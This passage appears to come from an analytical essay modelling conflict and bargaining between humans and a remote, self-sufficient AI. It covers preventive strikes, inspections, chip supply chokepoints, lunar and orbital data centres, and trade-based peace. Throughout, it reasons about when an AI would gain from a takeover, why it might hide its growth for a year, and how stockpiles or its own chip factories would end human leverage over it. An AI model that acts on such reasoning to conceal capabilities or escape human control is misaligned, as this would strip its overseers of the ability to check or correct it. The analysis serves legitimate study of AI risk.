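The same formula also gives humans a good reason to favor a refuge for the AI. If a remote site cut the risk of shutdown from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per period, submitting would be worth about 91, and a takeover would be worthwhile only if the AI's losses from it were less than about 8. An AI that feels safe has much less to gain from war. Whether it stays peaceful depends on how much the remote site also reduces those losses.

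Saklakov then lets humans respond. They can trust the AI or strike first, while the AI can cooperate or fight:

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| Humans trust | Both do well | AI takes over, humans do very badly |
| Humans strike first | AI is shut down, humans lose its benefits | Both pay heavily |

If the AI would lose by fighting humans who trust it, the game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone. In one, humans trust the AI and it cooperates, and in the other, each side attacks because it expects the other to. So an AI that prefers peace can still end up at war if humans don't know that it does. If the AI would gain by fighting humans who trust it, war is the only equilibrium.

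Saklakov also rules out peace when the AI is exactly indifferent. This is too strong, because neither side would gain by abandoning peace in that case, though it would be foolish to rely on that peace.

A bigger limitation is that a takeover in this model always succeeds. That assumption fits a high-power AI better than a moderate-power one, which might lose everything in the attempt. A real chance of failure would lower the value of fighting and make the peaceful equilibrium easier to reach. It would also make striking first more attractive to humans, who would be more likely to win.

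### Osirak and Iran

States have attacked nuclear programmes for the same reason that humans might attack a growing AI. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it had started running. The raid succeeded as a military operation, but its record as a way of stopping an Iraqi bomb is much worse. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear option without a firm plan, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a determined, secret weapons programme. That programme continued until the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed put an end to it. Defenders of the raid can reply that it closed off one route to a bomb and gained ten years, during which Iraq made the mistake of invading Kuwait.

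Iran was a harder target. Its programme was spread over several sites, and the enrichment plant at Fordow lay deep inside a mountain. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed the main sites. President Trump said the sites had been obliterated, but a leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay to the programme at months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is most of the way to weapons grade. After the attack, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors could no longer confirm where that uranium was. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again within nine months of the June strikes.

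Both attacks destroyed equipment and delayed the target, but they left it with the knowledge of how to rebuild and made it more secretive. An AI's chips and generators are like centrifuges because they are expensive and slow to replace. Its software is more like the knowledge, except that the AI can copy it in minutes. If a strike missed one copy, the AI might survive, having learned how humans fight and with no further reason to admit inspectors.

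The comparison is limited because a moderate-power AI, unlike Iraq's reactor, might retaliate. A strike on hardware could also cause a longer delay than the strikes on Iran did, because an AI that lost most of its chips and couldn't make its own might need years to replace them.

### How a deal could survive

Humans would have a motive for preventive war only if they expected a large shift in power, so the obvious response is to prevent the shift. Goldstein proposes slowing the growth of AI capabilities and ruling out self-improvement. Powell's condition suggests how tight a limit would have to be. If humans have a 90 percent chance of winning today and war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a limit that kept their chance above 65 percent would remove the motive for a preventive war. Merely postponing the growth wouldn't remove it, because humans would have the same reason to attack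 just before the limit expired.

The AI might accept such a limit out of self-interest. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving up some of its new strength if this prevents an attack, and that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. An AI could likewise cap its electricity use or leave a mineral deposit alone. Limits on things that satellites can see are the easiest to trust, but they do little to restrain growth that comes from better software.

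Gradual change can also help prevent war. Powell reports a result from Fearon's later work on states that bargain over territory, where each piece of land also makes its owner stronger. If small concessions shift power only slightly, the two sides never fight. The rising side asks for just enough each time to leave the other indifferent between accepting and going to war. A concession that shifts power suddenly, such as a mountain pass that transforms the next battle, can break this pattern.

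In that model, power shifts only through concessions. It would fit an AI that asked permission before building each new power station. It is a much worse fit for an AI that builds in secret, so on-site inspection matters partly because it gives humans the chance to refuse each expansion. But peace kept through concessions could still be bad for humans. They might agree to many small expansions, each too minor to fight over, and end up without the power to refuse the next one.

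Inspections also need to leave time to act. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. If an AI's relevant abilities doubled every four months, they would grow eightfold in a year, so inspectors would probably have to stay on site permanently.

That deal also shows that both sides can have reason for doubt. Inspectors repeatedly found Iran within the main limits, and the United States withdrew in 2018 anyway. An AI considering a similar deal would notice that an election could change the other side's policy. It would want a safeguard beyond a signed agreement, such as inspections that stop if humans break their side.

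### The example with unseen growth

On the remote island in the earlier example, humans had a 0.4 chance of success, the AI's property was worth 20 to them and the attack cost 20. With a future danger of 40, they gained 4 by attacking. Suppose the AI grows out of sight and the danger doubles to 80:

0.4 × (20 + 80) = 40, against 20 + 0 = 20

Attacking now leaves humans better off by 20. With all else equal, attacking would be a mistake only if trade were worth more than 20 to them.

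Humans can have the same reason to attack even if the AI has not grown at all. If they can't see the island and think the danger is equally likely to be 40 or 120, the average is still 80. An AI at 40 would gain by proving it, but an AI at 120 would try to fake the same proof.

Humans could also lose their opportunity by waiting. If another year of growth cut their chance of success to 0.15, the left side would fall to 0.15 × 100 = 15 and attacking would no longer be rational. This gives the AI a strong reason to stay hidden for that year and humans a strong reason to stop it from doing so.

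The history of Osirak suggests that *F* should count only the danger that an attack would remove. If a strike would remove half of the 80 and delay the rest, the gain from attacking falls back to 4.

Without trade, inspections would still have to bring *F* below 30. If the inspectors' findings also helped humans choose targets and raised their chance of success from 0.4 to 0.5, *F* would have to fall below 20.

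## What a remote AI would still need from humans

Humans would have less reason to fear an AI's growth if the AI needed them in order to grow. Today's data centres depend on human industry for almost everything, and moving one across an ocean wouldn't change that.

A remote AI's *independence* is the share of its full output that it could still produce without human supplies. This share depends on how long ago the supplies stopped. An AI on a well-stocked island might lose no output in the first month and nearly all of it within thirty years.

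On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR asks how far an industry's output would fall if every human stopped working in it. The answer has always been 100 percent in every major industry, because machines such as tractors need people to run them. She uses the word *adequacy* for the point at which machines could just about carry on alone. *Parity* comes when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the humans, and *supremacy* comes when output would rise if the humans left. Cotra thinks AI research is very close to adequacy and expects AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants, to follow. A remote AI would need adequacy in AI production to survive for long.

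### The supplies, from power to transport

Electricity is probably the easiest supply to secure. Solar panels typically lose about half a percent of their output each year, so after a decade they would still produce around 95 percent of what they did when new. To average one gigawatt, roughly what the largest data centres use, the AI would need about 100 square kilometres of panels in a sunny place, and batteries for the night. China makes more than 80 percent of the world's panels. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the large gas turbines, which also need a constant supply of gas. A nuclear reactor usually needs new fuel every eighteen months to two years.

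Seawater or cold air can do most of the cooling, but salt corrodes pumps and valves. A data centre also contains thousands of kinds of parts, and even a cheap one can stop a whole hall if it is missing. The AI could store spares or take them from broken machines. Large electrical transformers are harder to replace, since manufacturers build many of them to order and delivery can take years.

Advanced chips are the scarcest supply. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make almost all the fast memory used with them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Lee, Cotra says that AI companies are already straining TSMC's capacity.

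TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only commercial supplier of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. ASML gets the machines' mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. A supply that one party controls and the buyer cannot replace is a *chokepoint*. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell these machines to China, the world's largest manufacturer. By late 2025, Chinese engineers had reportedly built a prototype that produced the right light but hadn't yet made a working chip. A remote AI would start with far less industry than China.

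Silicon and iron are common, but some other materials come from very few places. China refines most of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all new gallium, and much of the purest quartz for the crucibles used to melt silicon comes from one small town in North Carolina. Chipmakers use modest amounts of these materials, so an AI could stockpile them more easily than it could replace ASML.

Humans still do most of the repair work. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who debates Cotra, expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and hire a person for the rest, because a simple robot with a human helper is cheaper than a humanoid robot. Those people could live on an island much more easily than on the Moon.

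Transport is a chokepoint mainly in space. SpaceX has launched more than 80 percent of all mass sent to orbit each year since 2023, according to its *S-1/A*, the prospectus it filed in June 2026 for its first public sale of shares. By the end of March 2026, the company had launched about 7,400 tonnes in total, less than an ordinary cargo ship can carry in one trip.

### How quickly the computers would fail

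An AI that lost its supply of chips wouldn't stop at once. If it starts with *N* chips and a fraction *f* of them fails each year, the number left after *n* years is

N × (1 − f)^n

Meta published unusually detailed failure figures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). During 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times and faults in the chips' memory did so 72 times. Those 220 failures amount to 1.3 percent of the chips in 54 days, or about 9 percent a year. At that rate, an AI without replacements would keep

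after 5 years: 0.91⁵ ≈ 62 percent

after 10 years: 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 39 percent

Half the chips would have failed after a little over seven years. This estimate is rough because some of Meta's faulty chips may have worked again after a repair, and training runs strain hardware. If gentler use cut the annual failure rate to 5 percent, about 60 percent of the chips would still work after ten years.

A stockpile could postpone the decline. A site with a million chips would lose 90,000 a year, so 900,000 spares would keep it at full strength for a decade if none failed in storage. But the AI would have to leave those spares idle instead of using them to think.

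The AI's position would still weaken relative to humans, because their chips would keep improving. If new chips doubled in performance every two and a half years, then after ten years each of the AI's surviving chips would have a sixteenth of a new chip's performance. Better software could make up for some of the gap, as it does now.

### An island, Antarctica, orbit and the Moon

| Place | Access | Power | Cooling | Resupply |
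|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperate island | Ship or aircraft, most of the year | Sun, wind, gas or nuclear | Seawater | Thousands of tonnes per ship |
| Antarctic coast | Ship in summer, often behind an icebreaker | Wind, nuclear or imported fuel; no sun for months | Seawater and cold air | Mostly once a year |
| Earth orbit | Rocket | Nearly constant sunlight in some orbits | Radiating heat | Up to about 100 tonnes per launch, if Starship works as designed |
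| Moon | Rocket and lander | Sunlight for part of each lunar month | Radiating heat | About a quarter of the mass that reaches Earth orbit |

Of the four sites, the island is by far the best place to run a data centre and the easiest for humans to reach. Antarctica's cold would cool the computers for free, but cooling is a small part of the cost, and if a supply ship fails to get through the ice, the site may be short of supplies for a year. The United States ran a small nuclear reactor at McMurdo Station from 1962 to 1972 to reduce the station's need for imported fuel, then went back to diesel.

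A satellite has to radiate its waste heat because a vacuum can't carry it away. A panel at 27°C radiating from both sides sheds at most about 920 watts per square metre. A one-gigawatt data centre would need a little over a square kilometre of these radiators, plus about three square kilometres of solar panels at 25 percent efficiency.

On the Moon, the two-week night is a more serious problem than the temperature swings that a commenter raised with archeon. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) estimates that machines could run for 70 percent of each lunar month near the poles, where some peaks are almost always in sunlight, but only 40 percent nearer the equator. In the paper's model of a growing lunar industry, this difference cuts the industry's final size by more than a factor of ten.

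Delivering things there is also expensive. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates that landing one ton near a lunar pole requires launching about four tons to low Earth orbit. If each of the 90,000 replacement chips weighed 2 kg with its mounting, a year's supply would weigh 180 tonnes. That would fill a small part of one cargo ship. Sending it to orbit would take two Starship launches, and sending it to the Moon would take about eight.

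### Orbital data centres in 2026

SpaceX bought xAI, the maker of the Grok models, in February 2026 and wants to put much of its AI computing in orbit. It expects to begin deploying AI satellites as early as 2028 and says there could be millions of them. It says solar panels in space can generate more than five times as much energy per unit of area as panels on the ground. The satellites would launch on Starship, a very large reusable rocket that had completed twelve test flights by the time of SpaceX's filing. The company expected Starship to start delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of 2026.

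Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said that space will be the cheapest place for AI within two to three years, according to Gizmodo. But Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reported in April that the company had warned investors that the plan relied on unproven technologies. American law requires companies to list such risks, and listing them also protects against lawsuits, so the warning shouldn't be read as a forecast of failure.

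The cost depends heavily on launch prices. SpaceX cites a NASA estimate of $2,700 per kilogram for the first Falcon 9 rocket and a historical average of $18,500. It wants Starship to cut that average by at least 99 percent, to $185 or less. In a 2025 study of its own design for AI satellites, Google estimated that launching an orbital data centre would cost about as much as powering one on the ground once prices fell to around $200 per kilogram. Google also has an interest in the idea, but its estimate is independent of SpaceX's. On these numbers, Starship would have to nearly reach its target before launch costs stopped being a serious handicap.

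Repairs could be a bigger problem than launches. The Next Web points out that every hardware replacement in orbit needs a launch, a docking or a robotic servicing mission, and that radiation can permanently damage circuits. Chips hardened against radiation are several generations behind ordinary ones. Operators could run three copies of each calculation and take the majority answer, but this would triple the hardware needed. If radiation and the lack of repairs raised the annual failure rate from 9 to 20 percent, only a third of the chips would still work after five years.

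Orbital computing is still tiny. Starcloud, a start-up, launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 in late 2025, while SpaceX's gigawatt-scale cluster is on the ground in Tennessee and Mississippi. An AI in orbit would also have no raw materials, so it would depend on launches for every replacement part unless it could mine the Moon or an asteroid.

### A factory that makes its own parts

Engineers have studied how to build an industry on the Moon without shipping all of it from Earth. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), from a 1980 NASA summer study, describes a factory that would land as a 100-ton "seed", dig up lunar soil and build copies of itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981) estimate that the seed would need between about 0.5 and 11.5 megawatts of power and could make 100 tons of its own components a year. If the number of seeds doubled every year after a first year of setup,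 there would be 512 by year ten, together making 51,200 tons a year.

The hard part is *closure*, the share of a factory's parts that it can make itself. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had put achievable closure at 90 to 96 percent by mass. The remainder, which engineers called "vitamin parts", included electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. At 95 percent closure, the first copy of the seed would need 5 tons of imports. By year ten, the factories would need about 2,560 tons a year, so the lunar industry would buy more and more from Earth simply by growing.

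The last few percent of self-sufficiency are the hardest to achieve. To supply nine-tenths of the materials for a kilogram of machinery, the factory would have to process between 2 and 14 kg of lunar soil. Supplying all of them would take 45 kg if the machines contained only 18 chemical elements, and nearly 3,000 kg if they used the 84 elements found in American industry. Parts pose a similar problem, because each machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own. *Are self replicating machines feasible* notes that the factory must also make all the tools it uses to make its components. The NASA study concluded that a machine economy could in principle be fully self-sufficient, but that nobody knew how small one could be.

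Closure by mass can also make a factory look far more independent than it is. Chips and bearings weigh very little, but a digger can't work without them. A factory with 96 percent closure could keep running until its stock of imported parts ran out, and then produce nothing.

Metzger and colleagues, most of them at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, suggest starting with less. They would land 7.7 tonnes of equipment on the Moon, including small excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, 3D printers and three assembly robots. This equipment would make a cruder second generation out of poor alloys, and each later generation would be better. The share of electronics made on the Moon would rise from 90 percent in the third generation to 100 percent in the sixth. In the slower version of their model, 12 tonnes landed over about twenty years grow into 156 tonnes of industry with 60 robots. In the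 faster version, 41 tonnes grow into as much as 40,000 tonnes with 100,000 robots.

At four tonnes in orbit for each tonne landed, even the 41 tonnes would need only two Starship launches. If the model is right, humans couldn't rely on launch costs to keep a lunar AI dependent on them.

But the paper calls its assessment very rough. It leaves out the cost of inventing the technology and of paying people on Earth to operate the robots by remote control. It also assumes that printers make 0.5 kg of parts an hour, when commercial ones managed 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At the slower speed, each generation might need ten years instead of two.

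Chips are the weakest part of the plan. One of ASML's newest chipmaking machines weighs about 150 tonnes, nearly as much as the entire lunar industry would weigh at the end of the plan's slower version. Metzger and colleagues expect the first lunar chips to be much cruder than Earth's but good enough for machinery in space. A strong AI would need vastly more of these chips than of Earth's, and more electricity to run them.

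### When AI might manage without humans

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers it plausible that within five to ten years an AI population could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. In the debate, she puts the chance of this at better than even within ten years. Lee puts it at less than 10 percent within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

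Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about the physical world. Cotra thinks that humanoid robots are held back more by their software than by their hardware, and the software is improving quickly. Lee replies that a robot is of little use if a motor in its elbow wears out every week. Six years before the debate, he saw delivery robots that worked well and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company behind them has grown, but the robots still aren't everywhere.

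Lee also doubts that AIs would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. Cotra answers that companies have a strong financial reason to train AIs on this kind of knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee accepts that companies will try to train AIs this way.

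Once AI and robots can do all the work, the economy could grow very fast. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. *The industrial explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought, estimates a similar rate for robot factories using current physical technology. By comparison, it reports that the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

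Binder expects that electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time, even if suitable AI arrived today. His calculation assumes an AI that can already do all human cognitive work, so it gives no date for independence from humans.

Independence would probably be harder for a remote AI than either forecast suggests. Cotra imagines humans dying of a plague and leaving their mines and factories to the machines, and Binder's tables describe an economy spread across a continent. An AI on an island would have to fit the necessary industries into its own territory or run them elsewhere with human permission. But an AI that only wanted to stay the same size would need much less industry than a growing population.

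A remote AI could also become independent of most humans long before it could do without them entirely. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. Lee thinks the number will remain very large, partly because the work is spread across many places, and a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile. If the number ever fell to a few thousand, a remote AI could house all of those people on its island, and the other eight billion would lose their leverage over it. Cotra worries that a small group of willing or coerced people would then be enough to sustain it.

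### The example with dependence

On the remote island in the earlier example, humans gained 4 by attacking. Suppose the AI still has to buy its chips from them. They expect it to grow more slowly, and *F*, the future danger, falls from 40 to 25:

0.4 × (20 + 25) = 18, against 20 + 0 = 20

Attacking now leaves humans worse off by 2. They also have the less damaging option of putting pressure on the AI by withholding supplies. The AI also has a stronger reason to avoid war, because if a war wrecked TSMC's factories, it couldn't replace its computers as they failed over the years.

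*F* falls only if humans know what the AI has in storage. A ten-year supply of spare chips would make the AI far less dependent on humans than its regular orders suggest, and humans might take the stockpile as a sign that it was preparing to fight.

An AI that tried to end its dependence would face the same suspicion. If it opened its own chip factory and *F* went back to 40, attacking would again leave humans better off by 4, so they might bomb the factory before it was finished.

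## Trade as a reason for peace

An AI that buys chips from humans has to pay for them, perhaps with medicines, software or metal. A war would end this trade for both sides. Supporters of trade argue that this loss can outweigh anything either side could win by attacking.

### From one large fight to many small sales

Salib and Goldstein make the most detailed argument of this kind. They begin with present law, under which the AI is property. Each side can attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or it can ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The payoffs are in arbitrary units, with the humans' payoff first:

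| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| Humans ignore the AI | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. Attacking is better for humans either way, and the same is true for the AI. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

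The two sides could sign a contract not to fight, but no court could enforce it. If one side broke it and won, there might be no court left, and perhaps nobody to sue. Salib and Goldstein therefore turn to ordinary sales, which pose the same problem on a small scale when courts won't enforce contracts (the buyer's payoff comes first):

| No contract | Seller doesn't deliver | Seller delivers |
|---|---|---|
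| Buyer doesn't pay | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Buyer pays | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

A buyer who takes the goods and keeps her money gets 5, and a seller who takes the money and keeps the goods does equally well. Each expects the other to cheat, so they don't trade. If the victim can sue, the cheat has to pay damages and legal costs, and the payoffs change:

| Enforceable contract | Seller doesn't deliver | Seller delivers |
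|---|---|---|
| Buyer doesn't pay | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Buyer pays | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

Now each does better by keeping the bargain, whatever the other does.

Each sale earns each side only 3, but sales can be repeated, and after 1,667 of them each side has earned 5,001. That is more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring, and a decisive attack can happen only once. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both humans and an AI with the right to make contracts would rather go on trading.

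The AI would also need the rights to own property and to sue people who damage it, because otherwise anyone could confiscate its earnings. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the assets of its victims, many of them merchants. Foreigners who had lent money to an imprisoned merchant couldn't get it back, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant.

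### How patient both sides have to be

In an appendix, Salib and Goldstein present a smaller game of three rounds. Honest trade is worth 4 a round and a one-sided attack is worth 10, so three rounds of trade, worth 12, are better than attacking. But they count the attack as worth 10 in total whenever it comes, as if the attacker lost everything it had already earned. An AI that kept the 8 it had earned in two rounds and then attacked would finish with 18. If an attacker can keep its past profits, they give it no reason to hold back, so peace depends on the trade still to come.

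It also depends on how much each side cares about that trade. Salib and Goldstein leave this out of their model and write that including it would generally just mean more sales before trade wins. That holds only for very patient traders. If each sale is worth slightly less to a trader than the one before it, because it comes later or may never happen, the total has a ceiling. With a reduction of *r* per sale, even an endless series of sales is worth only

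3 / r

This exceeds 5,000 only when *r* is below 0.0006, which means that each side can value next year's trade at most 0.06 percent less than this year's. If sales of the same size took place daily instead of yearly, the difference could be about 20 percent. An Antarctic base that sees one ship a year would therefore have to trade a great deal on each visit.

Another simplification makes trade look weaker than it is. In the first table, each side gets 3,000 from peace alone, but Salib and Goldstein drop it when they add trade. Two sides that traded would presumably still have their own land and machines. If they kept the 3,000, trade would have to add only 2,000. That would take 667 sales, and *r* could be as high as 0.15 percent.

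Even when trade is worth more than attacking, peace isn't guaranteed. Salib and Goldstein point out that their final game has two stable outcomes: both sides trade, or both attack because each expects the other to. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side and the other payoffs stay the same, humans expect to do better by trading only if they think the AI is more than 50 percent likely to trade too. That threshold falls to 10 percent if trade is worth 14,000 and rises to 99.9 percent if it is worth 5,001. So trade has to be worth much more than an attack before two suspicious parties can rely on it. Salib and Goldstein suggest giving AIs these rights early, while the AIs are still weak, so that humans show their intentions when they could have taken everything.

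### Why a superior AI might still hire humans

Trade requires both sides to have something to sell. The theory of *comparative advantage* explains how both can, even if one side is better at producing everything.

Suppose an AI can make 100 units of good A or 50 units of good B in an hour, and a human can make 1 unit of A or 2 of B. The AI is far better at both, but it gives up 2 units of A for every unit of B it makes, while the human gives up only half a unit. If they trade one A for one B, the human can spend an hour making 2 units of B and swap them for 2 units of A, which is twice what he could have made himself. The AI gives up 2 units of A instead of the 4 it would have given up to make the 2 units of B itself, which saves it 72 seconds of work. Both are better off at any exchange rate between half a unit of A and 2 units of A per unit of B.

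Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. It could maintain its own computers better than humans can, but steering a repair robot would use computing power that it could spend on finding primes. It might do better to hire a human in exchange for something like a vaccine formula, which it could easily provide. A more capable AI may gain more from handing over routine work, because each hour of its computing is worth more.

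Trade gives an AI a reason for peace only if humans don't use up the resource the AI is short of. People can live without advanced AI chips, so an AI short of chips has a reason to hire human workers. But people need energy to live, so an AI short of energy would do better to take over the power stations and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark."

A remote AI with its own power plants is better placed in this respect, because it doesn't draw on the same supply as humans. But many of the jobs humans could do for it, such as repairing server racks, have to be done on site. The AI could fly technicians to an island, but a technician on the Moon would need air, food and a rocket home, which together might cost more than a robot's computing time.

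### Trading and taking

Comparative advantage shows that both sides can do better by trading than by leaving each other alone. It doesn't show that trading beats taking.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example of trade saving an AI energy. A human needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The human makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers. The AI saves 10 joules because it spends 10 on the hamburgers instead of 20 on making its own video.

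But the human used 10,000 joules to make that video, and the AI could make 500 videos with that energy. Trade saves the AI 10 joules, while theft would bring in a thousand times as much, minus whatever the AI lost in carrying it out. The figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever the AI can put a human's land or energy to much better use. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes the general point that nobody has to pay people who can be robbed or forced to work. The point also applies to humans, who wouldn't lose the AI's services by attacking if they could capture its data centres and make the software work for them.

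In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that trade could save Earth only if Earth made more from its sunlight, by a superintelligence's own standards, than the superintelligence could. He compares this to the arrival of Europeans in America, where the labour of Native Americans wasn't necessarily worth more to the newcomers than their land. The colonists bought furs from Native Americans for generations, but they and their descendants also took most of the land as they grew stronger.

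A trade can also benefit both sides without paying each of them enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* raises this problem and notes that there are fewer horses than there used to be. In the earlier example, trade doubles the human's income to 2 units of A an hour, but he will still starve if food and rent cost 3.

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade can't restrain an AI that could win with almost no losses. They think such an AI would have to be extremely powerful, with weapons that killed quickly, left resources intact and gave humans no time to destroy anything out of spite. A less powerful AI would gain less from theft because it would expect losses from fighting. So trade may be enough to make peace the better choice for an AI of moderate power, as long as fighting would also bring it heavy losses.

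### How dependent the AI has to be

Mohseni asks whether peaceful trade would leave humans at least as well off as they were before AI. In his model, humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. An AI that doesn't care about humans gives them a share only because it needs their help.

Before AI, humans had all the resources. If AI makes each unit of resources *s* times as productive in human hands, humans can match their old standard of living with 1/*s* of those resources. If resources become four times as productive, for example, humans need a quarter of them.

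The largest share of the resources that the AI will give humans depends on its independence. At an independence of 0.6, the AI can produce 60 on its own. With human help, it can produce 100 if it keeps all the resources, or 70 if it hands over 30 percent of them. It therefore gains from handing over any share up to 40 percent. Humans need only 25 percent to restore what they had, so a deal is possible. At an independence of 0.8, the AI would hand over at most 20 percent, which is less than humans need.

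Keeping people alive, trained and equipped for the work the AI needs also takes some minimum share of resources. Mohseni's condition for a deal that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other is

independence < 1 − (the larger of 1/s and that minimum share)

If the minimum is no larger than 1/*s*, the limits are:

| Productivity of resources in human hands | Share humans need | Independence must be below |
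|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old level | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 times | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 20 times | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If keeping humans productive took 40 percent of all resources, the limit would be 0.6 in the last two rows as well.

The condition doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. An AI that became ten times as capable would produce ten times as much both with and without human help, so the largest share it would give up wouldn't change. The arrangement ends when the AI no longer needs human help, and an AI can become more capable without needing that help any less.

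As the table shows, growth reduces the share of output needed to support humans, but an AI that needs nothing from them and doesn't care about them has no reason to give them even 5 percent. Competition between several AIs for human partners would raise the amount humans receive, but only to the same maximum. Comparative advantage isn't enough to sustain the arrangement either, because it implies only that humans add something to the AI's output, while Mohseni's condition requires them to add more than the share they need. When tractors and cars replaced horses and mules in the United States, the animals could still pull things, but most of the population disappeared.

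Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee that humans keep their old standard of living, because an AI that bargains hard may give them much less than it could. Suppose the AI can't do without humans, resources are four times as productive, and a tenth of them is enough to keep humans working. On Mohseni's scale of human welfare, the old standard of living is 0.63, and a tenth of the resources would give humans only 0.33. If fighting the AI would leave them with half their old welfare, or 0.32, they would still do slightly better by accepting the tenth.

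Humans can also hold the AI to a deal by making sure it would lose a lot if the deal broke down. A fully independent AI would leave them the quarter they need only if it would lose more than a quarter of its output in a fight. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover, since this would harm an AI much more than it would harm people. An AI that made its own chips on the Moon would have less to fear from that system. Mohseni wouldn't call a peace kept by such threats mutually beneficial, because the AI would do better if humans didn't exist.

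The model simplifies a great deal, especially by treating human help as all or nothing, so 0.75 is not a reliable warning threshold. But it does show a conflict in the case for a self-sufficient refuge, because greater self-sufficiency makes an AI safer from human pressure while weakening the protection that trade gives humans against the AI.

### What trade has done for states

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether states that trade more fight less. John Oneal and Bruce Russett are the best-known supporters of the view that they do. In *The Kantian Peace* (1999), they compared pairs of states from 1885 to 1992, allowing for factors including distance, relative power, alliances and democracy. They measured trade as a share of each state's national income and used the lower figure, because they reasoned that the less dependent state is freer to start a dispute. Pairs with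 more trade were less likely to have militarised disputes.

Katherine Barbieri came to nearly the opposite conclusion in a 1996 study of the years 1870 to 1938. She found that very close economic ties went with more militarised disputes, although low or moderate ties might reduce them. She measured dependence as the share of a state's trade that was with one partner, while Oneal and Russett measured that trade as a share of national income. Suppose two countries each have a national income of 1,000 and total trade of 20, of which 15 is with each other. Their dependence on each other is 75 percent by Barbieri's measure but only 1.5 percent by Oneal and Russett's.

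The comparison with income is more useful for the attack rule, because *T* measures what the attacker would lose, not how the AI divides its sales. An AI that sold everything to Japan would look highly dependent on Japan, but Japan might lose very little if the sales stopped. Using the lower of the two figures also makes sense, because it would fall as the AI became more independent, even if humans bought more from the AI every year.

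Salib and Goldstein side with the optimists. They cite a 1999 review in which Barbieri and Gerald Schneider counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies that found the reverse. Counting studies is a weak way to tell which ones are right, and many of these studies use the same data.

It is also hard to tell whether trade causes peace, because companies avoid countries that might soon be at war with their own. In 2004, Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny tried to separate the two effects and found that conflict reduced trade but trade didn't reduce conflict. In 2010, Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied that trade does promote peace when the analysis properly accounts for the size of the states and the distance between them. Neighbours trade a lot and also fight a lot, so a study that handles distance badly can make trade seem to have no effect on peace,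 or even to harm it.

Erik Gartzke proposed in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) that open financial markets, economic development and similar foreign-policy goals explain much of the peace that others credit to democracy or trade. Markets matter partly because a leader who threatens war may lose investors. A leader who keeps making threats anyway is probably serious, and the other side learns this without a battle. That would help with information failures, which trade in goods doesn't obviously do. An AI that borrowed from human investors could send a similar signal, since the price of its bonds would fall whenever it made a threat. A remote AI that only swapped metal for chips would have no such market and couldn't signal this way.

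Some evidence also comes from trade within a country. Salib and Goldstein cite the economist Saumitra Jha, who studied Indian towns that had been medieval ports, where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. He found that these towns were about five times less prone to Hindu–Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950 than other towns. Muslim traders there had links to overseas markets that Hindus could not easily copy or seize. That condition is hard to meet, and humans may not be able to meet it for long if an AI can learn their skills.

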